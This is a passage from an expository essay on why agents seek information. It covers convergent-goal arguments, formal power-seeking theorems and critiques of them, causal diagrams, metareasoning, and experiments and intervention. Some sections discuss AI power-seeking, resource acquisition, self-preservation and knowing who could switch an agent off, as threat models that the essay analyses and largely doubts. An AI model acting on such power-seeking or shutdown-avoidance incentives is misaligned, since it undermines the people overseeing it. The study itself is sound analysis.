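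Finally, Sia tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones, which is unlikely if there are many. Sia will also tend to play Russian roulette if each round leads to another choice and the safe option ends the game, so this tendency is not a bias towards survival.

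Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, technology, resources or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot predict what it will choose once it is smarter.

Gallow does not say how the argument applies to gathering information. An agent about to read a test result cannot predict its next choice, which might count against reading the result. But reading it also lets the agent respond differently to each possible result, so the agent has more choices later.

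A small calculation suggests that the second consideration can easily outweigh the first. Suppose an agent has two possible acts, the world has two equally likely states, and a free observation would reveal the state. If the agent has an independent random desire for each combination of act and state, it looks 75% of the time. Half the time the best act differs between the states, so looking helps, and the rest of the time the agent is indifferent. If its desires also depend on whether it looked, as Gallow recommends, and follow a normal distribution, the figure falls to about 58%. It rises to about 85% with ten equally likely states, and above 99.9% with ten acts as well. In this example, looking leaves no more to chance than not looking, since the state varies either way. Even so, information does better on these assumptions than most of the items on Bostrom's list.

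The figures still depend on the assumption that gathering information uses up nothing the agent needs for other purposes. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any errand on the way, including gathering information, makes the outcome worse by delaying the milk.

The first step also assumes that an agent can ignore what it learns. This assumption can fail in variants of Newcomb's problem. In Gallow's version, Pay for Ignorance, an agent that decides one step at a time will give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing what the predictor expected, and end up with 9 instead of none. An agent that can commit to a plan will listen, stick to it and end up with 99. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because the probabilities in the trees do not depend on the agent's strategy.

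### Theorems about agents that already know everything

The best-known formal results on power-seeking came before Tarsney's, and they give information almost no role. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that spends resources in different regions of a universe and cares about the final state of some of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will strip resources from a region it does not care about if the resources gained make up for those spent and allow a better result elsewhere. Every action has one fixed result and the agent takes the best strategy, so no observation could improve its choice and information is worth nothing to it. They concede that this makes the agent "more or less omniscient".

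Their definition of a resource is broad enough to include technology, so a password could count as one. But it would only provide access, as a metal key does, because the agent would know exactly what it opened and what was inside before acquiring it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if an ideal agent would find a way to strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation to it would do the same if it could work out how. This reasoning fails for information, which the ideal agent doesn't need and real agents need because they fall short of the ideal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that limited agents may have further convergent goals, but their examples are computing power, becoming more rational and learning logical truths that are hard to compute. All of these address limits on an agent's thinking rather than a lack of observations.

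Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use Markov decision processes, in which the agent always sees the full state of its environment. They measure a state's power by the best reward the agent could get from there on, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two permanent states has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

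"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour keeping options open as favour closing them.

The theorems concern optimal policies, so the agent acts as if it knew exactly how its environment works. Turner and colleagues leave environments with hidden facts to future work, and extending the theorems to them is not straightforward. A standard trick is to treat the agent's possible beliefs as the states, but shuffling rewards among beliefs would produce agents that want to believe they are rich, as well as agents that want to be rich.

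An appendix comes closer to addressing the value of information. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final states. The agent can reach two of them only by finding a single action among an astronomical number. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and can expect a reward of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three of the final states, it can expect 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five, 5/6. The agent's power therefore grows as it learns, though they do not prove that it would choose to explore.

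In another example, they show that the move leading to more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. One move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because it is the more direct route. Similarly, someone who already knows where they are going has a reason not to go out of their way to gather information at a library across town.

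*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The theorems prove a weaker claim. They describe agents that are clever enough to take over the world but too simple to consider reasons against it. They don't account for what designers would do, the dangers they identify may have easy fixes, and they leave out moral understanding and motivation. These are good objections to the catastrophic conclusion, but several of them hardly affect the claim that agents will seek information, because a scrupulous agent needs facts too.

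One of Thorstad's examples does cause trouble for the argument. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering is optimal for most reward functions. A sensible agent might see that the new states are all much alike and stay out, but then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Or agents might really enter, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless.

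The calculation about looking has the same weakness. Its two states can be split into ten by adding details that no likely agent cares about, such as where dust has settled on a sensor. If the observation reveals these details, the agent's probability of looking rises from 58% to 85%, although nothing important has changed.

The objection about designers applies directly to the fourth step. Engineers do not pick goals at random, and Tarsney says the paper gives no argument that real AI agents' goals will be close to random. Designers who worry about power-seeking will try to train it out, but they will usually want their systems to gather information, since a system that diagnoses illnesses well has to order tests. The conclusion that capable agents will seek information may therefore be more secure than this argument for it, because it could rest on what particular tasks require instead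 of a claim about most possible goals.

### Some information or the same information

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that agents will want some information, not that they will all want the same information. Someone could predict that an unknown agent will seek information without knowing what it will seek.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for which facts an agent has reason to learn. The test uses a diagram with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility and others for relevant facts. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent sees that fact before choosing.

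In their example, a system aims to make someone fit by recommending how many calories they should eat. Calorie intake and physical activity both have arrows to fitness. Physical activity and the firmware (built-in software) of a fitness tracker both have arrows to the tracker's step count, which has an arrow to an estimate of walking distance. The system observes the step count and the estimate, but not the physical activity.

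An agent has an observation incentive for a fact if seeing it before deciding has positive value. This requires that the fact is not an effect of the decision, and that an open path in the causal diagram connects the fact to a utility that the decision affects. The path can follow arrows in either direction. A node that the agent already sees blocks any path through it, unless the path's arrows on both sides point into the node. In that case, the node blocks the path unless the agent sees it or one of its effects.

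Physical activity passes the test because it directly affects fitness. The step count passes because it is evidence of activity. The walking distance fails because its only path to fitness goes through the step count, which the system already has. The firmware passes because of the exception. Knowing that the tracker counts too many steps helps someone interpret a high step count.

An agent has an intervention incentive for a fact if being able to change that fact would raise the highest expected utility the agent could achieve. The test is to delete the arrows from useless observations into the decision in a causal diagram, and then look for a chain of arrows from the fact to a utility. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such an incentive, control and information. In their example, a system uses a step count to make fitness recommendations. It would benefit from changing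 people's physical activity, because exercise makes them fit, and this is a reason of control. It would also benefit from better firmware, because an accurate step count would improve its recommendations. An agent that upgrades its own sensors has this second, informational kind of reason.

The system can have an incentive to observe something without having an incentive to change it. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system has reason to look at them, but making them dirty would not make anyone fitter.

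Passing the test means only that the fact would be useful for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. A survey of the oil site that is right 55% of the time would pass, even though it is worth nothing with the payoffs given earlier. The diagram also doesn't show whether the agent can learn the fact. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may infer a fact it cannot see, or find a way to see it that the diagram leaves out, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

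Changing an agent's goal can change which facts are worth learning. Everitt and colleagues describe two universities that both want good students and see which department each applicant has chosen. One also wants to fill each department with the right number of people, while the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. Only the second has reason to learn an applicant's gender, and it can use the choice of department as a clue.

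Tarsney's last proposition explains why this problem is general. Many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power because neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's, and no complete ranking could be a weakly convergent goal while its strict part was strictly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets a good outcome with probability 1 under the first option and 11/12 under the second. An agent that cares about only one prize gets it with probability 1/9 under the first and 1/4 under the second. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type of agent is, and we cannot infer that from our ignorance of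 its goals.

Similarly, almost any agent may be better off with a free smoke alarm or a free metal detector than with neither. But the alarm helps avoid a disaster and the detector helps find a prize, so the theory does not predict which of them an unknown agent would want.

Tarsney can still compare some options that lead to different outcomes. If one set of lotteries contains a copy of another with the outcomes relabelled, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely in the first set's interior. So someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals could still predict that it would probably choose a precise instrument over a crude one, even if the two measured different things. They would be wrong whenever the agent needed what the crude one measured.

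Agents with very different goals might all want facts about their own instruments. Any agent that relies on a sensor has reason to know how often the sensor is wrong, whatever it uses the readings for. The case is weaker for facts that serve other convergent goals, such as where to find energy and who could switch the agent off. Agents will want these only as widely as they want resources and survival, and Gallow finds no general bias towards either.

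The overlap would be greater among agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects convergence to be most predictive for these agents, because almost every goal favours having that ability. An agent would need to know how to bring about almost any outcome, including those it did not want, to have such power. Agents with many rivals and no real chance of gaining it would have more reason to specialise.

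## How far thinking can replace observation

Tarsney's propositions treat gathering new evidence and extracting more from old evidence alike. In practice, each can replace the other only up to a point. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, shows where thought runs out. Let W be a fact about the world, X a record that bears on it, and Y the result of any calculation on X. Then

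I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits. So no calculation on a record can raise its mutual information with the world.

The proof is simple. Someone who has both the record and the result knows no more about W than someone who has only the record, because the second person could do the calculation too. Someone who has only the result cannot know more than someone who has both. For example, an oil test that is right 80% of the time provides 0.27 bits about whether the site will pay, and no software can extract more from the reading. If thinking takes no time or resources, the calculation also cannot raise the best payoff available to an agent, since any choice based on the result could have been based on the record.

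X has to include everything the agent already knows, and nothing from outside may enter the calculation. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to language models trained on text written by language models. If the process is closed, the new text can hold no more information about the world than the process began with. Random choices don't help unless they depend on something correlated with the world. A program that checks answers or an environment that responds to the model can help, because each can act as a new observation channel.

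### Information an agent has but cannot use

The inequality does not account for the computing power that calculation requires. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power would decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

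Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that an agent can actually carry out. They take the method in V that best predicts W without the record, and measure its average error as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. They then do the same for the best method that can use the record. The difference is the usable information:

I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W given X)

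If V contains every possible method, usable information equals the mutual information. Like Good's theorem, the definition requires that the agent can always ignore the record, so usable information is never negative.

Suppose an enemy sends a message of two binary digits, with all four messages equally likely. The attack will come by sea if the digits differ and by land if they match. The message contains one bit about the attack, but an analyst who can use only one of the digits gets no usable information, because that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way the attack comes. If a clerk compares the digits and writes down whether they match, the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

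Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violations of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes them as compatible with it, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality concerns mutual information and the gains are in usable information. An agent's usable information cannot exceed the mutual information as long as the agent can represent the correct starting probabilities for W. Thinking can bring the agent closer to that limit, but raising it requires a new observation.

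Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide a dataset into what an agent with limited computing power can learn and what looks like noise to it. They choose the program that can predict the data within a given computing budget and that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. The number of bits needed to encode the data with the program is the data's time-bounded entropy.

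Both depend on the budget. A good random-number generator might stretch a 128-bit key into a million binary digits. The digits contain at most 128 bits of uncertainty, but a program without the key or an impractical amount of time would find about a million bits of noise and almost no structure. (This assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.)

The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how much an agent can gain by computation alone. It reached superhuman strength at chess without studying any human games. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so by classical measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet its network stores megabytes of information about how to play.

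In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues took a row of 32 binary cells and updated it four times by a fixed rule that set each cell's new value from its previous value and those of its two neighbours. A language model had to predict the final row from the first, with h of the starting cells hidden. Its uncertainty fell to h bits and stayed there. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were trying all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells. If that pattern holds, revealing one more cell would halve the computing needed and remove one bit of uncertainty that no amount of computing could remove.

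A learner with limited computing power can sometimes get more from the same facts if the task is harder. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games that listed either the moves followed by the final board, or the final board followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it and later did better at judging which side was ahead. For a fixed dataset, however, Finzi and colleagues' estimates of learnable structure level off as computing grows, at a level that depends on the dataset's size.

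### Choosing between thinking and looking

An agent with unanalysed data could gain from either thinking or observing more. It can compare the two because the value of each is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the value of the resources used. James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed valuing computation this way in 1968, Good as a way to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises. An agent should keep computing until no further computation has positive value, and then act.

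An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources would have no use for further computation, because it would already have the answer, but it could still have a use for an observation.

Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) divided the value of computing into its benefit to a decision and its drawbacks, such as delay. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied this to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She needs a ventilator at once if she is in respiratory failure, but otherwise a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Her doctors should therefore use one only if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold.

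Horvitz and colleagues' program calculated upper and lower bounds on such probabilities from a network of 37 medical variables. In a typical case, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, more calculation cannot change the decision, and delay may harm the patient. They found that the bounds could reach this point well before the calculation was complete. Even a complete calculation would give only the probability based on the recorded symptoms. If that were 50%, only new evidence, such as a blood test, could make the diagnosis more certain.

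The same mathematics covers both sources of evidence. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies an agent that can gather evidence about its options, at a fixed cost per piece, before choosing one. The evidence might be physical samples from a batch of products or computer simulations. The paper proves that the best strategy gathers, on average, no more pieces than the value of perfect information divided by the cost per piece. In the oil example, perfect information is worth 0.2, so at a cost of 0.01 per piece the agent should expect to gather at most 20 pieces. It might occasionally gather many more if the results keep cancelling out.

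A simple rule is to choose next whichever of thought and observation has the higher expected gain per unit of cost, if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose the agent with the oil site has an old seismic record that nobody has analysed. Analysing it would cost 0.01 and give the right answer 80% of the time. A new survey would cost 0.06 and be right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent.

| Situation | Gain per unit of cost from analysis | Gain per unit of cost from survey |
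|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.100 / 0.01 = 10 | 0.150 / 0.06 = 2.5 |
| After a favourable analysis | 0 | 0.086 / 0.06 = 1.4 |
| After an unfavourable analysis | 0 | 0.021 / 0.06 = 0.4 |
| At the start, if analysis costs 0.05 | 0.100 / 0.05 = 2 | 0.150 / 0.06 = 2.5 |

The agent should begin by analysing the record. Repeating the analysis gains it nothing. If the result is favourable, the survey is now worth its price, so the agent should switch from thinking to observing. If the result is unfavourable, the agent should take the well that is certain to pay.

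If the cost of analysis rises to 0.05, the better choice also switches, and the agent should start with the survey. After the survey, analysing the old record is worthless even at zero cost, because neither result from the record would outweigh the survey.

At the original prices, the agent's best plan has an expected payoff of 0.602 after costs. Free analysis would raise this to 0.612 and a free survey would raise it to 0.650, so this agent has more reason to want a survey ship than a faster computer.

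The rule does not always find the best plan. If analysis costs 0.02 and the survey 0.05, the ratios are 5 and 3, but starting with the survey is slightly better (0.600 against 0.596) because the survey makes the analysis unnecessary. Hay and colleagues also show that an agent that considers only one step at a time tends to stop too early, as it would with the weak oil tests that were useful only in combination.

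*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents that operate software through its screens. It weighs the benefits of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results against the time they take. Thinking and looking are not always clearly distinct for such agents, because seeing something may require a click, and a tool that returns information may also change something.

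### The falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bold claim about how much a powerful mind could learn from very little data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people notice stars flickering in a pattern, one bit per second. They receive about four million bits, which form a grid, and then nothing until the next grid arrives ten years later. By thinking about a few such grids for decades, they work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

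Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it. But he claims that people come nowhere near these limits.

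titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that the frames could not support either theory of gravity. According to Newton, all masses attract each other. But two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton to anyone who does not know about the Earth.

The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and their centres are half a metre apart, the force in newtons is

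F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure for the force is about right, but the post gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹², more than ten times too small. In empty space, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds instead of 0.1, and the apples would meet after about 30 hours instead of five days.

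titotal's conclusion survives the correction. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and three frames from an ordinary webcam last less than a tenth of a second. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the attraction between the apples.

Several other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull equally on everything, or objects might simply accelerate downwards when nothing stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the agent has to assume an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. Even then, it could not tell whether the force weakens with the square of distance or the cube, because under an inverse-square law gravity changes by only about three parts in ten million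 over a one-metre drop.

In 1797 and 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. As titotal says, nobody does an experiment like this by accident, and Cavendish used purpose-built equipment. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, and put lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones. At the same distance, a 160 kg ball pulls 1,600 times as hard as an apple. The wire supported the rod's weight, so a slight sideways pull was enough to twist the wire. An enclosure kept out draughts.

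Cavendish also determined the Earth's density, which no video of falling apples could reveal. How fast things fall depends on G multiplied by the Earth's mass, so a larger G and a lighter Earth would produce the same video. Newton had guessed that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water, but nobody could know he was right until Cavendish's measurement gave about 5.5.

One reply to titotal is that Yudkowsky's claim was about considering general relativity, not believing it. titotal notes this reading but argues against a stronger one, that the agent would give the theory a fairly high probability. The weaker claim is much more plausible, but the webcam data adds little to it, since the mathematician Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry that Einstein needed without any such data. Having the right theory on a list is still useful, because the agent then knows what to test.

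Another reply is that the laws of physics are short. They might fit into a kilobyte of code, while a few video frames can contain megabytes. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, in which an agent considers every computable theory and halves a theory's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Enough data would then pick out a short theory, but only if that theory predicts the data better than its rivals do. Suppose general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than Newton's theory. Its starting weight is then 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, and a million frames that both theories predict equally well would leave that ratio unchanged. For a falling apple, their predictions differ by about one part in a billion. The agent must also describe the camera and the scene, which may take many more bits than the laws.

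A real image would also contain light, shadow and colour, so an agent might learn more physics from it than titotal allows. But most of the bits in an image may be of little use. Finzi and colleagues found that over 99% of the information in one collection of small images was noise to the models they trained. A far more powerful system might find more structure.

The most important reply, which titotal concedes, is that a real AI would start with much more than three frames. Its training data could include Cavendish's result, centuries of astronomy and general relativity. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the need for experiments will probably limit AI much less than people expect, because Einstein deduced so much from so little data. People also disagree about how much the need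 for experiments would slow science down.

Einstein is a good example of what thought can do with an existing record, but that record was not small. It included precise measurements of planetary orbits and experiments on light and falling bodies. A Cornell program found laws of motion from data on position and velocity, but *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an online discussion, similarly objects that people had already done the hard part by choosing what to measure.

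The supplement's better point, about uncertainty in general, is that when experiments are expensive, as with satellites, it can be cheaper to build something that depends little on which theory is true. Such a design is not always available. For example, an untested drug may have no dose that is both useful and safe whatever the drug turns out to do.

### Which questions need a new observation

An agent can settle a question by thinking alone if the answer follows from what it already knows, as with the best move in chess or the validity of a proof.

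Old data can settle a question if they contain evidence of the answer, even if nobody has understood that evidence yet. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the difference, which gave strong evidence for the theory without any new observation. But astronomers needed new observations, made during the 1919 eclipse, to test the theory's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight.

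An agent cannot settle a question by thinking or by using old data if everything it knows fits several answers about equally well. The exact value of G was such a question before Cavendish's experiment. The amount of a rival's sealed bid is another, and the effect of an untested compound may be too. For some causal questions, even new observations are not enough, and the agent has to intervene.

An agent cannot always tell whether more thought would help. The output of a good random-number generator looks just like real noise to an agent without the key. The agent might spend years searching real noise for a pattern, or give up when there is one to find. If someone nearby might have the key, the agent would do better to ask them.

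## Why agents need to act on the world as well as watch it

Suppose an agent can watch cells through a microscope but cannot touch them. It wants to know how two genes, X and Y, affect each other. Each gene is active in half the cells, and the two match in 90% of them. Perhaps X controls Y, so that X is active at random and Y copies it 90% of the time. Or perhaps Y controls X in the same way. Both explanations predict these frequencies:

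| | Y active | Y inactive |
|---|---|---|
| X active | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X inactive | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Every possible observation of this kind is equally likely under both explanations, so an agent that starts with even odds will still have even odds after observing a billion cells. It could make progress by watching something else, such as which gene switches on first.

Now suppose the agent can suppress X. This is an intervention, meaning that the agent sets a variable directly, so the variable's usual causes no longer affect it. Y will then be active in only 10% of cells if X controls Y, but still in 50% if Y controls X. Finding Y active in exactly one of ten treated cells is about 40 times as likely if X controls Y as if Y controls X.

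A hidden third gene might control both X and Y. Suppressing X would then leave Y at 50%, just as it would if Y controlled X. To tell these two explanations apart, the agent would have to suppress Y and see whether X changed.

Passive observation can leave many causal questions open. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) describes systems in which a single on/off variable drives two layers of others. With ten variables in each layer, there are 100 possible links from the first layer to the second. All 21 variables always match when left alone, whichever links exist. If every pattern of links is equally likely, a passive observer has at most one chance in 10³⁰ of working out what every intervention would do. But an agent that can intervene finds every link in ten experiments. In each one, it switches off a different first-layer variable, repeating this often enough to see which second-layer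 variables always go off with it.

Emadi chose these systems to make watching as useless as possible. If random noise sometimes made the variables differ, an agent that already knew which ones directly affected which others could calculate the effects of interventions from passive data.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. The first is about what one variable indicates about another, the second is about what will happen if someone sets a variable, and the third is about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Pearl writes P(Y given X) for the first kind and P(Y given do(X)) for the second. In the gene example, the probability that Y is active given that X is inactive is 0.1 under both explanations, but the probability given do(X inactive)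 is 0.1 under one and 0.5 under the other.

Businesses face the same problem. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a company that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The company cannot work this out from its sales data alone, because customers may change their behaviour in response to the new price.

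Mistaking an observed correlation for the effect of an action can be deadly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug saves them but kills everyone else. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, which no one else has, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The people who take it are therefore mostly the ones it helps.

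Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem. Roughly, it says that answers to one kind of question almost never determine all the answers to the next kind, meaning that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Whatever the true system is, some other system would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to at least one intervention, and no amount of computing power can tell the two apart from those observations alone.

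An agent can still draw some causal conclusions from passive data despite the theorem. Suppose it has the drug records, including blood pressure, and knows that nothing else influences both who gets the drug and who survives. It can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure and weight the results by how common each blood pressure group is. For the drug this gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25, the correct survival rate if everyone took it. But the records do not contain the knowledge that makes this calculation valid, so the agent has to get it elsewhere, such as from the doctors or an earlier experiment.

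### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments an agent needs in the worst case to find all the causal relations among N variables. If it can randomise only one variable per experiment, it needs N − 1 experiments (for N above 2). If it can randomise any number at once, it needs log₂ N + 1, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, the agent needs 999 experiments if it randomises one variable at a time, but only ten if it can randomise many together.

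Four experiments are enough for eight variables. An experiment that randomises one variable in a pair and leaves the other alone shows whether the first affects the second. If the first has no effect, the second might still affect it, so the agent also needs an experiment that randomises neither, or only the second. The agent can number the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, then randomise those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and those whose third digit is 1 in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the two. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides anything that affects it, so the agent needs a fourth experiment in which it randomises nothing and only watches.

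An agent with more actuators therefore needs fewer experiments. If it could randomise two of the eight variables at a time, five experiments would be enough.

Observation can sometimes replace an experiment. If two variables are unrelated to each other but each is related to a third, the third must be their common effect, provided there are no hidden causes. The worst case is a system in which every pair of variables is directly linked, because this pattern never appears there.

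These counts are optimistic in other ways. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the agent sees. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are statistically related, which in practice takes many trials. With hidden causes, they conjecture that N variables would never require more than N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N experiments on several at once. For eight variables, that means eight single-variable experiments or six on several at once.

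### Choosing the questions

Agents can also gain by choosing what to observe, even when cause and effect are not in doubt. Suppose a seal fails above some unknown temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows whether it fails at one temperature. An agent that chooses its tests can start at 0.5, then try 0.25 if the seal failed or 0.75 if it held. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale.

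If the agent instead receives results at random temperatures, the nearest result on each side of the threshold will be about 1/n away after n tests. It takes about 1,000 tests to bring this distance down to 0.001. By then most new results are useless, because only about one in 500 falls in the gap where the threshold might be.

This advantage depends on the question. Suppose the seal fails only within an unknown band 0.001 wide. Each test that the seal survives then rules out only a small part of the scale. Working through the scale in order takes 500 tests on average, and testing at random takes about 1,000, so choosing the tests only halves the number needed. Unreliable results also reduce the advantage. If the outcome near the threshold is mostly chance, the tests that halve the range are the least reliable, and the agent has to repeat them many times.

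The agent must also see each result before choosing the next test. If it has to order all its tests at once, the best it can do is space them evenly, which again takes about 1,000. With two rounds it needs 62, because 31 tests divide the scale into 32 parts and 31 more divide the part containing the answer into another 32. If each round takes a week, ten tests run one at a time take ten weeks, two rounds take two, and 1,000 simultaneous tests take one. An agent in a hurry may therefore want a large laboratory even though it knows how to manage with few tests.

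An agent can choose what to observe without intervening. When it decides which old medical record to open, it changes nothing about the patient and still cannot tell whether one thing causes another or only occurs alongside it. An agent that heats a seal to test it both chooses what to observe and intervenes.

### Acting and testing at the same time

An agent at work can rarely stop to experiment, but it may learn from its ordinary actions. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem in 1960 and 1961 under the name "dual control". In such a problem, each action moves the system towards or away from the goal and also produces evidence about how the system works.

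Suppose a room is one degree too cold, and someone may have wired the heating dial backwards. Turning the dial by u changes the temperature by u or −u degrees, with equal probability. The agent wants to keep the squared error small. If it considers only the next hour, its expected error is

½(u − 1)² + ½(−u − 1)² = 1 + u²

so it does best to leave the dial alone. It then learns nothing, faces the same choice an hour later and leaves the dial alone again. After ten hours, its total error is 10. An agent that plans ahead will turn the dial by, say, 0.1. This raises the first hour's expected error to 1.01, but the agent then knows which way the dial works and can remove the error completely. If the thermometer is unreliable, the agent will need a larger turn to see the effect, and the test will disturb the room more.

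In Feldbaum's solution, the agent plans over its beliefs, so it accounts for what each action will reveal. As in Murphy's maze, the full calculation is usually intractable. It is also unnecessary in some standard problems, where the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the system and nothing it does can change how much it learns.

An observer may therefore find it hard to tell which of an agent's actions are for gathering information. For example, turning the dial by 0.1 as a test looks like a feeble attempt to warm the room.

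### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can affect what it later observes, which they called empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and its later observations as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most bits that the agent could send to its own sensors through the world:

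empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; later observation)

Suppose a robot on a grid can see its position and can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits. Over two steps in the open it can reach 13 squares, which raises its empowerment to 3.7 bits.

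Empowerment is zero for an agent with a camera and no actuators, because nothing it does affects what it sees. It is also zero for an agent with a powerful arm and no sensors. An agent that has eight actions with different results but can see only whether a light is on has at most one bit of empowerment, and a ninth action would not help. A better sensor could raise that to three bits. If the agent had a detailed camera and only two actions, it would need more actuators instead.

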